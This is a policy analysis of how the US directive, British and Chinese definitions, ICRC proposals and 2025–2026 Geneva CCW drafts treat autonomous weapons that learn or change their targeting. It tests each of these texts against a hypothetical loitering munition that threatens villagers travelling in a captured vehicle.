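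The directive requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The US government says that no single level is appropriate for every weapon, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the Geneva talks, describes the directive's wording as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make targeting "decisions". It adds that the machine need not assess whether a target is a military objective, which is close to Wood's view that the law binds the people who attack.

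The directive is more demanding about testing. Engineers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request input from its operator. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must go through testing again. The 2023 version also requires the department to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off if it behaves in unintended ways.

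The roadmap and the directive are compatible if engineers can predict how a weapon will behave in surroundings they cannot foresee. This is realistic for some behaviour. Testers can check that a munition stays inside its area whatever the weather or the enemy does, without predicting its route, but they cannot check in the same way that it will respond sensibly to a situation none of them has imagined. The retesting rule also makes it impractical for a munition to keep learning in flight, because nobody can retest it between one vehicle and the next. An army could still let its munitions learn from each mission and test the new version before the next.

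In the United States, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is first used, with exceptions for some kinds of system. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent, though Congress must now be told. An army is also most likely to send a weapon into conditions it hasn't been tested in when the need is urgent.

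### Britain's very high bar

British military doctrine once set a much higher standard for calling a machine autonomous. In a 2011 note on uncrewed aircraft, and again in a 2017 publication, the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry expected the system's overall activity to be predictable, though its individual actions might not be.

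The British definition resembles mission command, and it describes the best version of the munition in the armoured-vehicle case, which would vary its actions to serve its commander's purpose. But Britain used the definition to describe machines that did not exist and that it said it did not intend to build. A munition that matched shapes against a profile and attacked without human approval counted as automated under this definition, so a promise not to build autonomous weapons did not cover it. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments.

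The ministry's 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle, and left the type of human control to be decided case by case. It also warned that live supervision could be a handicap, for example when a ship has to shoot down a very fast missile. In 2023, a second Lords committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

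Britain therefore replaced its test of what the machine understands with a test of human involvement. This closed the loophole for simple weapons, because a crude munition needs human involvement as much as a sophisticated one. But the policy no longer specifies whether understanding a commander's intent would be an advantage. An army that followed it could buy either the munition with fixed rules or the one that interprets its orders, as long as suitable people were involved.

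### China's fifth characteristic

China put adaptation into its definition for the opposite reason. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapon systems:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
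- It learns by interacting with its surroundings, and expands its functions and abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

China called the last of these "evolution". The American roadmap presented unforeseen behaviour as an improvement, but the Chinese paper presented it as one feature of a weapon that the world should worry about. In the same month, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not a ban on developing them.

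A second Chinese paper, in 2022, divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have all five characteristics, and acceptable ones. The acceptable ones may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people can suspend them at any time.

Very few weapons count as unacceptable. A weapon that nobody can stop, that attacks indiscriminately and that expands its abilities beyond its makers' expectations would be useless to any commander, so armies would lose almost nothing by banning it. The ban would not cover most real weapons, because they lack at least one of the five features, and it would not cover a weapon that expanded its own abilities but had an off switch.

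The two categories also do not cover every weapon. In the armoured-vehicle case, operators can no longer suspend the munition once jamming has cut its radio link, so it does not meet the requirement that an acceptable weapon can be suspended at any time. But it is not unacceptable either, because it attacks only what matches its profile and does not learn during flight.

### What the Red Cross would rule out

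In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. It proposed regulating the rest by limiting the kinds of target, the length and area of an operation, and the situations of use. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present, and would require humans to supervise them and be able to step in.

The ban on unpredictable weapons also covers weapons that don't learn. A hand-written program may be too complicated for its users to predict, and a simple mine is unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it. A system that has stopped learning might be permissible if its users understood its effects well enough. A weapon that changes how it selects targets after activation is much harder to accept, because its users only understand how it worked before the change.

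The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week of the experts' talks, records the ICRC's delegate explaining that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC does not ask for constant control of the machine, so its position leaves room for a munition that varies its route or makes a second pass, but much less room for one that varies what it attacks.

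The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the organisation wants to exclude people as targets of autonomous weapons. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

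### The text in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so any member can block one. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the CCW's group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible future instrument.

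The group defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition does not depend on whether the weapon learns or adapts, so it covers both a munition that follows fixed rules and one that interprets its orders. This avoids the weakness of the old British definition and the Chinese one, which treated only sophisticated weapons as autonomous.

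In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that which components make up a weapon system can also change. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack it. These roles can shift with circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination will count as the weapon system. Engineers could test every component without testing the combination that carries out a particular attack.

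In their December 2025 draft, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the chair had proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Israel welcomed the change because it thought people could read the old phrase as requiring continuous supervision. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan its use and decide to activate it. Britain agreed with the new wording and added that human mechanisms are only one part of the control an army needs. On that view, software that keeps a weapon within its limits, such as Arkin's governor, could also count as control.

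Opponents of the change feared that it would allow people to be left out. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to add the word "human" to both nouns. Bangladesh warned that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural". The new word order was kept, judging by the chair's summary of the agreed elements a few days later.

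Delegates disagreed more about human control after launch. Ireland had proposed changes to strengthen the link between judgement and control, and the delegates discussed a phrase under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which would contradict autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is strong for a gun that shoots down missiles but weak for a munition that circles for two hours, and negotiators could write different rules for the two.

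**Changes to the mission.** The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is the provision most relevant to weapons that adapt. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the word "significantly" worried some participants. The draft did not define it, and the system might in effect determine which changes were significant.

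The draft that the experts considered in September was firmer, according to Human Rights Watch, which praised it for ensuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. On the final day, Turkey said it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript. Autonomous navigation is harmless enough, but self-protection could allow a weapon to attack something its commander never selected, so much would depend on how narrowly the commander defined it.

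The December draft did not forbid machine learning, but it would have required states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and to test weapons in realistic simulations. An earlier version had also required weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January to the removal of this requirement. According to the ICRC, the July draft restored the four terms.

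At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described the agreed result more generally, as a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had caused important deletions at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise found that the final report did not reflect all the experts' progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

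The American directive is stricter than the December draft in one respect. It requires weapons changed by machine learning to be retested before use, while the draft says that states "should" review significant modifications. A government can therefore place firm limits on its own adaptive weapons and still oppose a treaty about them.

### Two more years

At the CCW's review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. They will decide whether to make it legally binding only after the drafting is finished.

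The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. It had said in September that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. China had called for a next step that all members could accept, but had not said at that meeting whether the result should be binding. Turkey opposed treating the experts' work as a step towards a treaty.

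Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

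Russia's argument is somewhat persuasive in the armoured-vehicle case, since the commander already has a duty to take precautions. But he learns nothing about the villagers if the munition sends him no information. Existing law does not settle how much a weapon must be able to detect, or whether it may change its behaviour as a result. States will have to settle these questions in national policy, at least until the experts finish their work.

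### The villagers' vehicle under three texts

The table applies the American directive, the December 2025 Geneva draft and the ICRC's proposals to three versions of the munition. The first strikes whatever fits its target profile. The second may hold fire if it finds evidence that its order does not fit the situation. The third revises its own target profile during flight.

| Text | Strikes every match | May hold fire | Revises its profile in flight |
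|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after testing and approval | Allowed after testing and approval | Must be retested after the change |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Allowed if users can anticipate and limit its effects | Allowed on the same condition | No significant change to the mission without a person |
| ICRC proposals | Allowed against armour, but not where civilians are present | Allowed on the same terms | Prohibited if people cannot predict its effects |

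The directive would probably not save the villagers from the munition that strikes every match, because the vehicle is inside the permitted area, the two hours have not run out and nothing prompts the munition to break off. Tests against adaptive adversaries might not help, because testers would try decoys and jamming but might never think of civilians who find a new use for a captured vehicle. The requirement to detect unintended consequences is more relevant. Taken seriously, it would oblige the designers to give the munition some ability to recognise misfit, but they could reasonably claim to have met it with a munition that recognises buses and hospitals.

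The Geneva draft would require the commander to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. He might meet all these limits and still launch the munition over the villagers' valley. He also might not be able to call it back, because the draft requires that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition that blows itself up after two hours would therefore comply without any radio link.

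The limit on the number of engagements matters because munitions of the same type share the same flaws. The chair's September proposal left the limit out, and the ICRC and several states asked for it to be restored. A munition that explodes on its first target can engage only once anyway, so the limit would protect other villagers only if it applied to all the munitions in an operation together.

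The ICRC's proposals would protect the villagers by keeping autonomous weapons away from places where civilians live. The rule that seems most relevant, restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, would not protect them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would save the bus, which is not military by nature, but the villagers are in a military vehicle, which the weapon could still attack. The ICRC claims only that the risk is lower for such objects, not that it is eliminated. The proposed ban on targeting people would not help either, since the munition responds to the vehicle and not to its passengers.

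All three texts also take a cautious approach to weapons that change, but the firmer Geneva wording could prevent a weapon from becoming safer. Suppose that the munition detects the stretchers, holds fire, and for the rest of its flight stops treating vehicles with people lying on them as targets. A rule that only a human may change target parameters would forbid this. The rule would also forbid the munition from adding buses to its target list, a far more dangerous change.

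A commander could avoid the difficulty by authorising the munition in advance to spare any vehicle that appears to be out of the fight, as Turkey's interpretation would allow. The experts could also write the distinction into the text in 2027 or 2028 by letting a weapon narrow its target parameters without human involvement but never widen them. They could require the munition to report what it had spared as soon as it had a communications link, so that an enemy could not exploit this unnoticed.
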